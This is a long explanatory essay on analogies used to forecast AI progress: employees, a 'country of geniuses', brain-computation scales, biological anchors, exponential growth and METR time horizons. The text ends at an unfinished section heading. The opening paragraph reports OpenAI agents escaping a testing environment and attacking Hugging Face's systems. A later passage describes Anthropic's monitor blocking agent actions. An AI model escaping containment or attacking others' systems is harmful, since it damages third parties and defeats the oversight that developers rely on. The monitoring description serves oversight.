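Employees who do serious harm can lose their jobs, their reputations and sometimes their liberty, and knowing this makes most of them careful. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A human intern who did that might face prosecution, but in this case the responsibility fell on OpenAI, which paused some of its training and tightened its security.

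Companies therefore watch AI agents in ways that few employees would tolerate. Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. An employer may also want a person in a job just so that someone is answerable for it, which could delay the automation of jobs that AI can do.

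Comparing AI to an employee who rises gradually through the ranks can understate how quickly AI could spread, because AI systems can be copied. A firm with an excellent junior employee has to hire and train somebody else to get a second one, but it can run as many copies of an excellent AI system as it has chips for. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic had over 30,000 agents at work at any one time. The first AI system that can do a job could soon be doing it in thousands of places. All the copies would have the same blind spots, whereas a second human employee might notice what the first one missed.

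Job titles also imply a fairly even set of skills. Interviews work because a person who answers difficult questions about programming can almost certainly follow a meeting and remember a deadline. OpenAI calls AI systems "spikey", with strengths and weaknesses very different from those of people, so an excellent result on one task is weaker evidence about the next. (A human intern also gets better at the job over the summer, while a model's weights normally stay the same.)

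On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, it also published an essay by Pachocki called *An Alien Mind*, which makes a very different comparison. Kahn summarizes the essay as saying that AI is akin to an alien lifeform, "grown more than designed", and that people can't assume it will follow human principles. The alien comparison is a warning not to trust AI as one would trust a colleague, even when handing it the work of an intern.

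### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extended the comparison beyond a single employee. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a future AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Like a smart employee, it would complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

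By late 2026, AI had arguably met the first condition in mathematics. It had not met the condition of working alone in every area, since Anthropic's own figures for August show people directing or supervising AI throughout the company's research.

Critics of the "country of geniuses" image point to the Manhattan Project, in which a government gathered geniuses in one place. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, cost about $74 million of the project's $1.9 billion, or about 4%. More than 80% of the money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. The critics conclude that a country of geniuses would soon be waiting for factories, materials and equipment.

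The comparison shows that thinking is only one ingredient of a large project. If Los Alamos had cost nothing, the bomb would have been only 4% cheaper. The design was still essential, because the uranium would have been useless without it. Better thinking can also reduce the other costs. Oak Ridge used three methods of enriching uranium, partly because nobody knew in advance which would work best, and a cleverer team might have needed fewer.

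Amodei had anticipated much of this objection. His essay compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from hiring more of them once it has run out of planes. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- Experiments, machines and living cells take time, however fast the scientist thinks.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
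- Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits slow things down.
- Physical laws rule some things out.

These limits greatly reduce Amodei's estimate of what the geniuses would achieve. A million copies working at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million people, yet he predicts they would speed up biology only about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks a hundredfold speed-up is unlikely because many discoveries depend on earlier ones and each needs its own experiments.

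Amodei therefore disagrees with the critics mostly about how long the other ingredients would stay scarce. He expects them to hold AI back heavily at first, then less and less as AI finds ways around them. For example, it might design faster experiments, or drugs so effective that a short trial is enough to prove they work. The Manhattan Project's budget can't settle that question, because it shows what the factories cost when scientists of the 1940s designed them.

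## AI on a scale of brains, from insect to mouse to human

Comparisons between AI and brains are older than those based on what people do, such as school grades and job titles. They are also the most mathematical of the popular comparisons, because they involve ranking natural minds from insects through mice to humans, estimating how fast a computer would have to run to match each one, and using the falling price of computing to predict when computers will do so.

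### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, needed an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing. He took it from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because it does something roboticists also program computers to do: it detects edges and movement in an image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons in three steps:

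1. A human retina checks about a million patches of the image ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

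The third step is the shakiest because it assumes that nerve tissue that plans and talks is no harder to imitate, gram for gram, than nerve tissue that detects edges. Moravec checks the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a human brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the estimate consistent with the match. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

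With an exchange rate, Moravec could rate other animals too. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he used them to describe the robots he expected:

| Mind | MIPS | What a robot with this much power could do |
|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 | Follow a few landmarks along a fixed route |
| Guppy | 1,000 | Find its way reliably around unfamiliar places |
| Lizard | 5,000 | Do simple chores, exactly as programmed |
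| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from its successes and failures |
| Monkey | 5 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing in a simulated world |
| Human | 100 million | Abstract and generalize |

He expected the lizard by 2010 and the human by 2040. A typical personal computer in 1999 needed to become about a million times as powerful to match a human brain, which takes 20 doublings. How long that takes depends on the pace:

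- 20 doublings at one a year, the pace of the 1990s, take 20 years, until 2019.
- 20 doublings at one every 18 months, the pace of the 1980s, take 30 years, until 2029.
- 20 doublings at one every two years, the earlier pace, take 40 years, until 2039.

Moravec wrote that the "present pace" would close the gap in 30 or 40 years, but by his own figures it would take 20. His date for humanlike robots therefore left room for a slowdown.

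The scale also gave Moravec an explanation for AI's disappointing record. Computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec (1998) points out in *Power and Presence* that the money available to AI researchers fell just as fast. They went from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations, and their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. If researchers spent thirty years working with less than an insect's brainpower, their failures are weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to build.

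Unlike many people who use analogies, Moravec said what would prove him wrong. If robots with computers as powerful as the whole brain still lacked some animal or human skill, brains would have some ability that computers lacked, and scientists would have to find out what it was.

### The flood

Moravec's other analogy, better known today, is a landscape of human abilities that computers slowly flood. Height represents how good people are at something. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, had reached the foothills, and at that rate would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

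Evolution explains why some human skills are harder for machines to match than others. Animals spent hundreds of millions of years getting good at seeing and moving, but our ancestors didn't need arithmetic to survive. People are bad enough at arithmetic that a simple machine can beat them. Walking across a cluttered room is difficult, but people do it so well that they don't notice.

The flood and animal analogies can create opposite expectations about the order of AI progress. On the animal scale, machines first learn to get around like a lizard and learn abstract reasoning last, whereas in the flood they master theorems long before they can match people at moving around. Moravec could hold both views because he thought reasoning programs already existed and would become humanlike once engineers joined them to robots that understood the physical world. But the flood has been a much better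 guide to what machines would do first. AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics, while robots that can do most household chores are still rare.

The flood analogy is also misleading because water is level, which implies that AI that has reached a certain height in one place has covered everything lower down. But chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, which Moravec might have put near the top, years before they could reliably multiply large numbers without a calculator.

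### Kurzweil's charts

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the animal scale into a widely seen chart. It plots how many calculations per second $1,000 will buy against the year, with a logarithmic vertical axis. Kurzweil marks the levels of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains combined, and a rising curve crosses them one after another.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recounts Kurzweil's 2001 estimate that matching a human brain would take 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which a $1,000 computer would reach in 2023. Kurzweil expected the same money to buy ten billion times as much computing power by 2049, or roughly one human brain's worth for every person alive.

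Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. If the computing power of machines doubles every year, the two estimates give dates less than eight years apart, and even a 1,000-fold difference would shift the date by only about ten years. The method is appealing because exponential growth turns a large uncertainty about the brain into a modest uncertainty about the date, as long as the growth continues and computing power is what matters.

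Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, once asked Kurzweil why the curve continued so smoothly after it passed the human level. He argued that if machines could think as well as people, and then thousands of times faster, they should design better computers much sooner. Kurzweil replied that AI's faster research was what would keep the trend going. That is possible, but the curve would then have quite different causes before and after the human level.

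### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the 2000s that a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, because all human brains have nearly the same design. People usually picture the two at opposite ends of the scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Tim Urban made it popular in 2015 with two long illustrated essays on the blog *Wait But Why*.

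In Urban's version, AI climbs past ants, birds and chimps while people look on with amusement. It then reaches the level of a rather stupid person and almost immediately becomes smarter than Einstein. The lesson is that people shouldn't count on a long period in which AI is about as clever as they are. This usefully corrects the school and employee comparisons, in which human levels take up most of the scale.

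Urban also relayed Kurzweil's chart. He wrote that $1,000 bought about a millionth of a human brain's computing power in 2005 and about a thousandth in 2015, so it should buy as much as a whole brain has by 2025. He added that raw power alone would not make a computer intelligent.

A short distance between two people on the scale doesn't show that AI will cross the human range quickly, because two minds can have similar designs and it can still take a lot of work to get a machine from the level of one to the level of the other. Chess is a good test because players have numerical ratings. Moravec charts the best programs rising from about 800, a beginner's rating, in 1956 to over 2,700, world champion level, in 1997. Crossing the human range took about forty years and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines of play the machines could explore.

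On school exams, by contrast, AI went from below the median student to above most students in less than a year. The width of the human range therefore seems to depend on the task and on how fast AI is improving.

### Biological anchors

The most careful version of the brain comparison is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a four-part report from July 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Cotra tries to predict when we will have "transformative AI" (TAI), which would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. TAI is a different milestone from AGI, though people often treat forecasts of the two as interchangeable.

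Moravec and Kurzweil mostly asked how much computing it takes to run a mind. Cotra asks how much it takes to train one, which for a neural network is far more. The method has three stages:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra uses about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure.
2. Use this, or some other fact about biology, to estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
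3. Project when somebody will be able to afford that many, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

Nobody knows which biological fact is the right one for the second stage, so Cotra uses several, called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work through. It treats training a model as equivalent to a child growing up, and takes 32 years, or about a billion seconds, as the time a person needs to become fully productive:

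10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Because machines learn less efficiently than children, Cotra then multiplies by 1,000, a figure she admits is somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3, for example, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Babies may also start with knowledge from evolution, such as a rough idea of what a face looks like. The result is 10²⁷ operations.

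The evolution anchor assumes that developers have to repeat the whole process that produced human brains. Cotra supposes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time during the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying these gives a total of 10⁴¹ operations.

She puts most weight on three neural network anchors. They are based on a network that does about 10¹⁶ operations a second and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable parameters, slightly fewer than the number of connections in the brain. Bigger networks need more training examples, and experiments on smaller ones indicate roughly how many more.

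Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty is the horizon length, or how long each training example lasts. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one that is learning to run a company might get none for years. Cotra therefore uses a short horizon (typically about half a minute), a medium one (about nine hours) and a long one (about a year).

The genome anchor also assumes long examples, but the network has only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design anything so compact.

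The last column of this table is a simplified calculation that starts from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and assumes that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. That is close to the 3.6-fold annual growth that the blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), attributes to the report's forecast.

| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Year at a constant pace |
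|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2043 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2050 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2056 |

The largest anchor is a hundred trillion times the smallest, but the dates are only 28 years apart. Cotra's actual calculation gives a spread of probabilities for each anchor and allows growth to slow, partly because there is a limit to how much computation better algorithms can save. She also raises the lifetime anchor to about 10²⁸, because if 10²⁷ were enough, companies could probably have bought transformative AI already for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had.

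Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, reports that the weighted anchors together gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2026 he judged the 2052 date about twenty years too late. Alexander also found that the stranger anchors hardly affect the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the medium neural network anchor would give nearly the same answer.

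### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was a mistake. The best argument in his 2021 essay, a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, is about electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people understand less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

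He breaks the date of AGI down into three factors:

- how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a graph;
- how much researchers know about building minds, which is much harder to plot;
- how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

AGI arrives when the computing power available reaches the amount required. Biology gives one data point about that requirement, the amount evolution needed without any knowledge of how to build intelligence. He argues that even a perfect forecast of computing power can't give a date unless we also know how quickly that knowledge will grow and how it will change the amount required.

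Moravec's record shows that a forecaster can get the hardware right and miss a cost that matters more. In 1988 he estimated that the brain did 10 trillion operations a second and projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody knew how to turn one into a mind. Programmers in 1988 wrote a chess program and ran it, so Moravec had no way to foresee that AI would come to depend on huge training runs, which cost far more than running the finished system. The example is a little unfair to Moravec, who argued in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person and that AI would have to wait for cheap machines.

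Cotra's report accounts for progress in knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the computation required every two or three years. Yudkowsky replies that this treats new ideas as if they only reduced the computation that old ones need. At that rate, he argues, researchers with only the techniques of 2006 could have built a program that played Go at a professional level by using 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players a decade later. He thinks this is plainly false, because some ideas make possible what no affordable amount of computation could have achieved without them.

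Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, says in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he would take the human brain's 20 watts seriously as a benchmark for AI if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and had begun to recognize speech and images as it approached the human brain's. He thinks AI has followed something like this pattern with computation, though not with power. In his view, the amount of computation can be informative even if brains and computers use it differently, as long as more of it reliably makes AI better.

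Karnofsky's main reply is that Yudkowsky misunderstood the report's purpose. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. The report estimates when one expensive, brute-force route to transformative AI will become affordable. The estimate is a soft upper limit on the date, because transformative AI will arrive sooner if someone first finds a cheaper route through the kind of discovery Yudkowsky expected.

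Cotra had made a similar point in the report, in passages that Karnofsky quotes. She expected her model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data or regulation might delay it, and to underestimate the chance by 2075, when somebody would probably have found another way to build it. But she treated her median of 2052 as a rough central estimate, because she thought other considerations pushed in the opposite direction, so readers could reasonably take it as her best guess.

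An upper limit holds only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky doubted that too. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. That looks less plausible now. Alexander concludes that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and from algorithmic gains that researchers can measure as multiples of computation, as Cotra assumed. He also concludes that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has replaced deep learning. He does credit Yudkowsky for arguing that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would get impatient and invent something better, and that AI would come before 2050 in both cases.

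The brain comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether AGI is likely to be decades or centuries away. It is much worse for deciding between 2030 and 2050, because that depends on how fast algorithms improve, and brains provide no information about that.

### Why a single line is disputed

All of these scales except the flood put minds in a single order, which depends on what the scale measures. Moravec converts brain size into computing power. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, so it should rate about 300 million MIPS and rank well above the human. The village idiot and Einstein should rank about equally because their brains were about the same size. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's scale is supposed to measure ability, but it has no unit, so nobody can calculate the distance between any two points on it.

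Measured ability also depends on the task. Moravec rates a human at 100 million MIPS because a computer would need that much power to do what a human brain does. But a person doing a computer's work by following its instructions one at a time reaches less than a millionth of a MIPS. These two ratings differ by a factor of 100 trillion, the same as the gap between Cotra's smallest and largest anchors. Deep Blue also has two ratings, 3 million MIPS at chess and 1,000 at everything else.

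People who defend a single line can answer that it is meant for general ability, and that a human is obviously more capable than a mouse, which is more capable than an insect. That works fairly well for animals, which all have to find food, avoid predators and reproduce. Machines don't, so they can have combinations of abilities that no animal has. In 1995 an experimental vehicle called Navlab V steered itself for more than 95% of a trip from Washington, D.C., to San Diego using a 25-MIPS laptop, which Moravec's scale places just above an insect and far below a guppy.

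## AI progress as an exponential curve

Forecasts based on comparisons with the brain depend on computing power growing exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every period. In another popular explanation, which doesn't involve brains, AI progress compounds while people expect a straight line, so the effects will surprise most of them. Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude relies on the same idea. Writers who explain it without a graph usually use a familiar example of doubling, such as grains of wheat or cases of a disease.

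### Wheat and viruses

In an old story, the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The eighth square holds 128 grains, 64 more than the seventh. The sixteenth holds 32,768, but someone who expected each square after the eighth to add another 64 would predict only 640. The first half of the board takes about 4.3 billion grains, or roughly 200 tonnes, which a kingdom could supply. The whole board takes about 18 quintillion grains, more than a thousand times the world's annual wheat harvest.

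The wheat and chessboard story explains well how a long stretch of unimpressive progress can come just before an enormous change. But the wheat doubles on each square because the inventor sets that rule, and nobody has set such a rule for AI. The story's ending matters as much as the doubling. The ruler runs out of wheat, which shows that limited resources can stop exponential growth.

Epidemics are a better comparison in one respect, because there is a reason they grow exponentially, which is that infected people infect others. If 100 people have caught a virus and the total doubles every three days, 102,400 people will have caught it after 30 days, half of them in the last three.

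In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs a small AI company, compares AI progress to the start of the Covid pandemic. The essay drew more than 72 million views on X, according to SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million*. Shumer asks readers to think back to February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric and the world was about three weeks from changing completely. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. His evidence comes mostly from his own job, where he says he can describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours, and return to finished work that is better than he would have done himself. He expects lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years.

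Critics mostly attacked the comparison with Covid. Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* points out that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. Coogan also objected in *AI Is Not Covid*. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026) summarizes the argument made on his technology show that Covid threatened everyone at once, but AI will affect one sector after another. The show's hosts also noted that American employers had just added about 130,000 jobs, twice the forecast, though one month of hiring is weak evidence about the next five years.

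Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a rebuttal that borrows Shumer's title, focus more on tone. They argue that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that AI is an opportunity to use rather than an epidemic to wait out. This is a little unfair to Shumer, whose main advice was to spend an hour a day using AI, but readers may remember the pandemic comparison better than the advice.

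Shumer's comparison combines two curves, one for what AI can do and another for how widely people use it. He separates them himself in one passage, where he writes that the ability to cause massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026 but would take time to ripple through the economy. Pavón's objection is a strong one against expecting adoption to explode in three weeks. It has little bearing on how fast the technology improves. (Engines, too, improved for a long time before they displaced horses.)

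### Why people expect straight lines

The claim that people underestimate exponential growth has good experimental support. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who assumed the index would keep rising by 93 a year, as it did in the last year, would guess only 613. In experiments like this, they often found that two-thirds of participants guessed less than a tenth of the correct figure. Telling participants about exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

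In late March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States on how people perceived the growth in Covid cases. In the first, participants saw it as roughly linear. In the other two, the researchers told some participants how to avoid this mistake, and those participants gave higher estimates and were more supportive of social distancing. So instruction can help, at least with a particular outbreak in the news, even though it failed with Wagenaar and Sagaria's abstract series.

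Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply this research to AI. They note that the bias affects even highly educated people who know about it, and they partly blame it for the public's lack of reaction to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and rapidly becomes superhuman. They also blame people's reluctance to think about death and the lack of any link to everyday life. The bias is a plausible cause, but their tests don't separate it from the other two.

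All of these experiments gave people a quantity that was growing exponentially, and they show that people underestimate such growth even when they accept that it is exponential. The results are not evidence that AI progress is exponential. Someone who has learned to distrust linear extrapolation can also make the opposite mistake of seeing exponential growth where there is none.

### How METR measures a time horizon

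To find out whether AI progress is exponential, someone has to measure it over many years, and ordinary benchmarks are bad at this. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and nobody can compare the scores. METR's solution, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was to put easy and hard tasks on one scale by asking how long each takes a skilled person. The method works like this:

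1. METR collects tasks, nearly all in software and AI research, which range from one-second questions to projects of many hours. In one of the long ones, the programmer has to match payments that arrive out of order in different currencies and time zones without counting any of them twice.
2. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks. According to a review of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours.
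3. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, that is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70, because the slowest person has more influence on it.
4. AI models attempt the same tasks, with no time limit, and METR records how often each one succeeds.
5. METR fits a curve to each model's results. Success falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

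METR uses a logistic curve, which has an S shape. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's horizon, then

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ˢ)

where *s* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is always one half. For a model with a one-hour horizon and *s* = 1, the curve gives:

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 95% |
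| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The horizon at 80% success is therefore a quarter of the horizon at 50%. Real models can be close to this ratio. On METR's charts, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%.

### From two seconds to a working week

When METR published the chart in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could manage two-second tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage 50-minute tasks, a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings in six years. The horizon has grown faster since. The figures below come from the same review and from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).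 METR changed its tasks over time, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours |
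| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The doubling time depends on the start date used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more long tasks, gives 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November.

Turning a doubling time into a date takes one extra step. A person works about 167 hours a month, so going from a one-hour horizon to a working month takes

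log₂(167 ÷ 1) ≈ 7.4 doublings

Going from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take a working month, or about 167 hours, requires about 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months at the original pace of one doubling every seven months, or 30 months at the latest pace of one every four. The best models reached one hour around February 2025, so they would reach a working month in mid-2029 at the original pace or in August 2027 at the latest one. Starting instead from GPT-6 Astra, which can complete tasks that take a working week, leaves only about two doublings. Those would take until late 2027 at the original pace or spring 2027 at the latest one.

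Even people who work with exponential curves professionally can guess too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, revisits a forecast she made in January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. She had expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best models were at about 40. Cotra had assumed exponential growth, but she expected the horizon to double more slowly than it did.

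The recent points are also the least certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In the January revision, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

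### What the hours mean

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that the model can work unattended for 12 hours. The model might finish such a task in ten minutes or run all night, and its horizon would be the same. Because it fails half the time at that length, someone who hands over 12 hours of work cannot simply trust the result.

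A 12-hour time horizon also doesn't cover everything a person could do in 12 hours. Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing it sensibly, which no set of software tasks can test. He also complains that METR has no figures for 95% or 99% success, the levels that matter for reliable work. On the simplified curve above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

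Witkin makes two more objections in *Against the METR graph*. The first is that the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score them automatically, they involve no other people or AI agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. METR acknowledged this in the original paper. The second is that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative group.

The motivation of METR's human participants also matters. A half-joking post called *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which people and Claude Opus 4.5 do equally well, and gets over 800,000 years from METR's data. If well-motivated people would have been about twice as good on the longest tasks, the same method gives 36 minutes. METR's own method is much less fragile, but it also depends on how hard a few dozen people tried.

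These criticisms cast more doubt on the height of the curve than on its slope. If the people METR timed took twice as long as they should have, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew, for instance if people were especially slow on the longest tasks, which only recent models can do. That is possible, and it is a good reason to time more people on long tasks.

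METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), partly addressed the complaint about realism by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks whose answers a computer can't check, such as choosing a research project.

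### METR inside Anthropic

AI progress would most closely resemble an epidemic if each generation of AI helped build a better one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The most direct evidence for it comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for the assessment.

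METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and it thought hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could not explain why the speed-up had lasted.

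Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify but argued that publishing the evidence could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's team had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have suggested that growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of the acceleration. The benchmark scores are good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but the 80% figure depends much more on METR's judgment.

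If the speed-up is real, extending the old line is too cautious. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the horizon would grow from one hour to a working month in 15 months instead of 30. A feedback loop could also make each doubling faster than the last. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time, the 7.4 doublings from one hour to a working month would take about 22 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40), at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. Something would obviously intervene first, but the formula can't be used to predict what or when.

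Small changes in assumptions move the forecast date a lot. The blogger Zvi reports that Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from around 2030 to 2027, largely because of METR's assessment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

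### Nine minutes at Google

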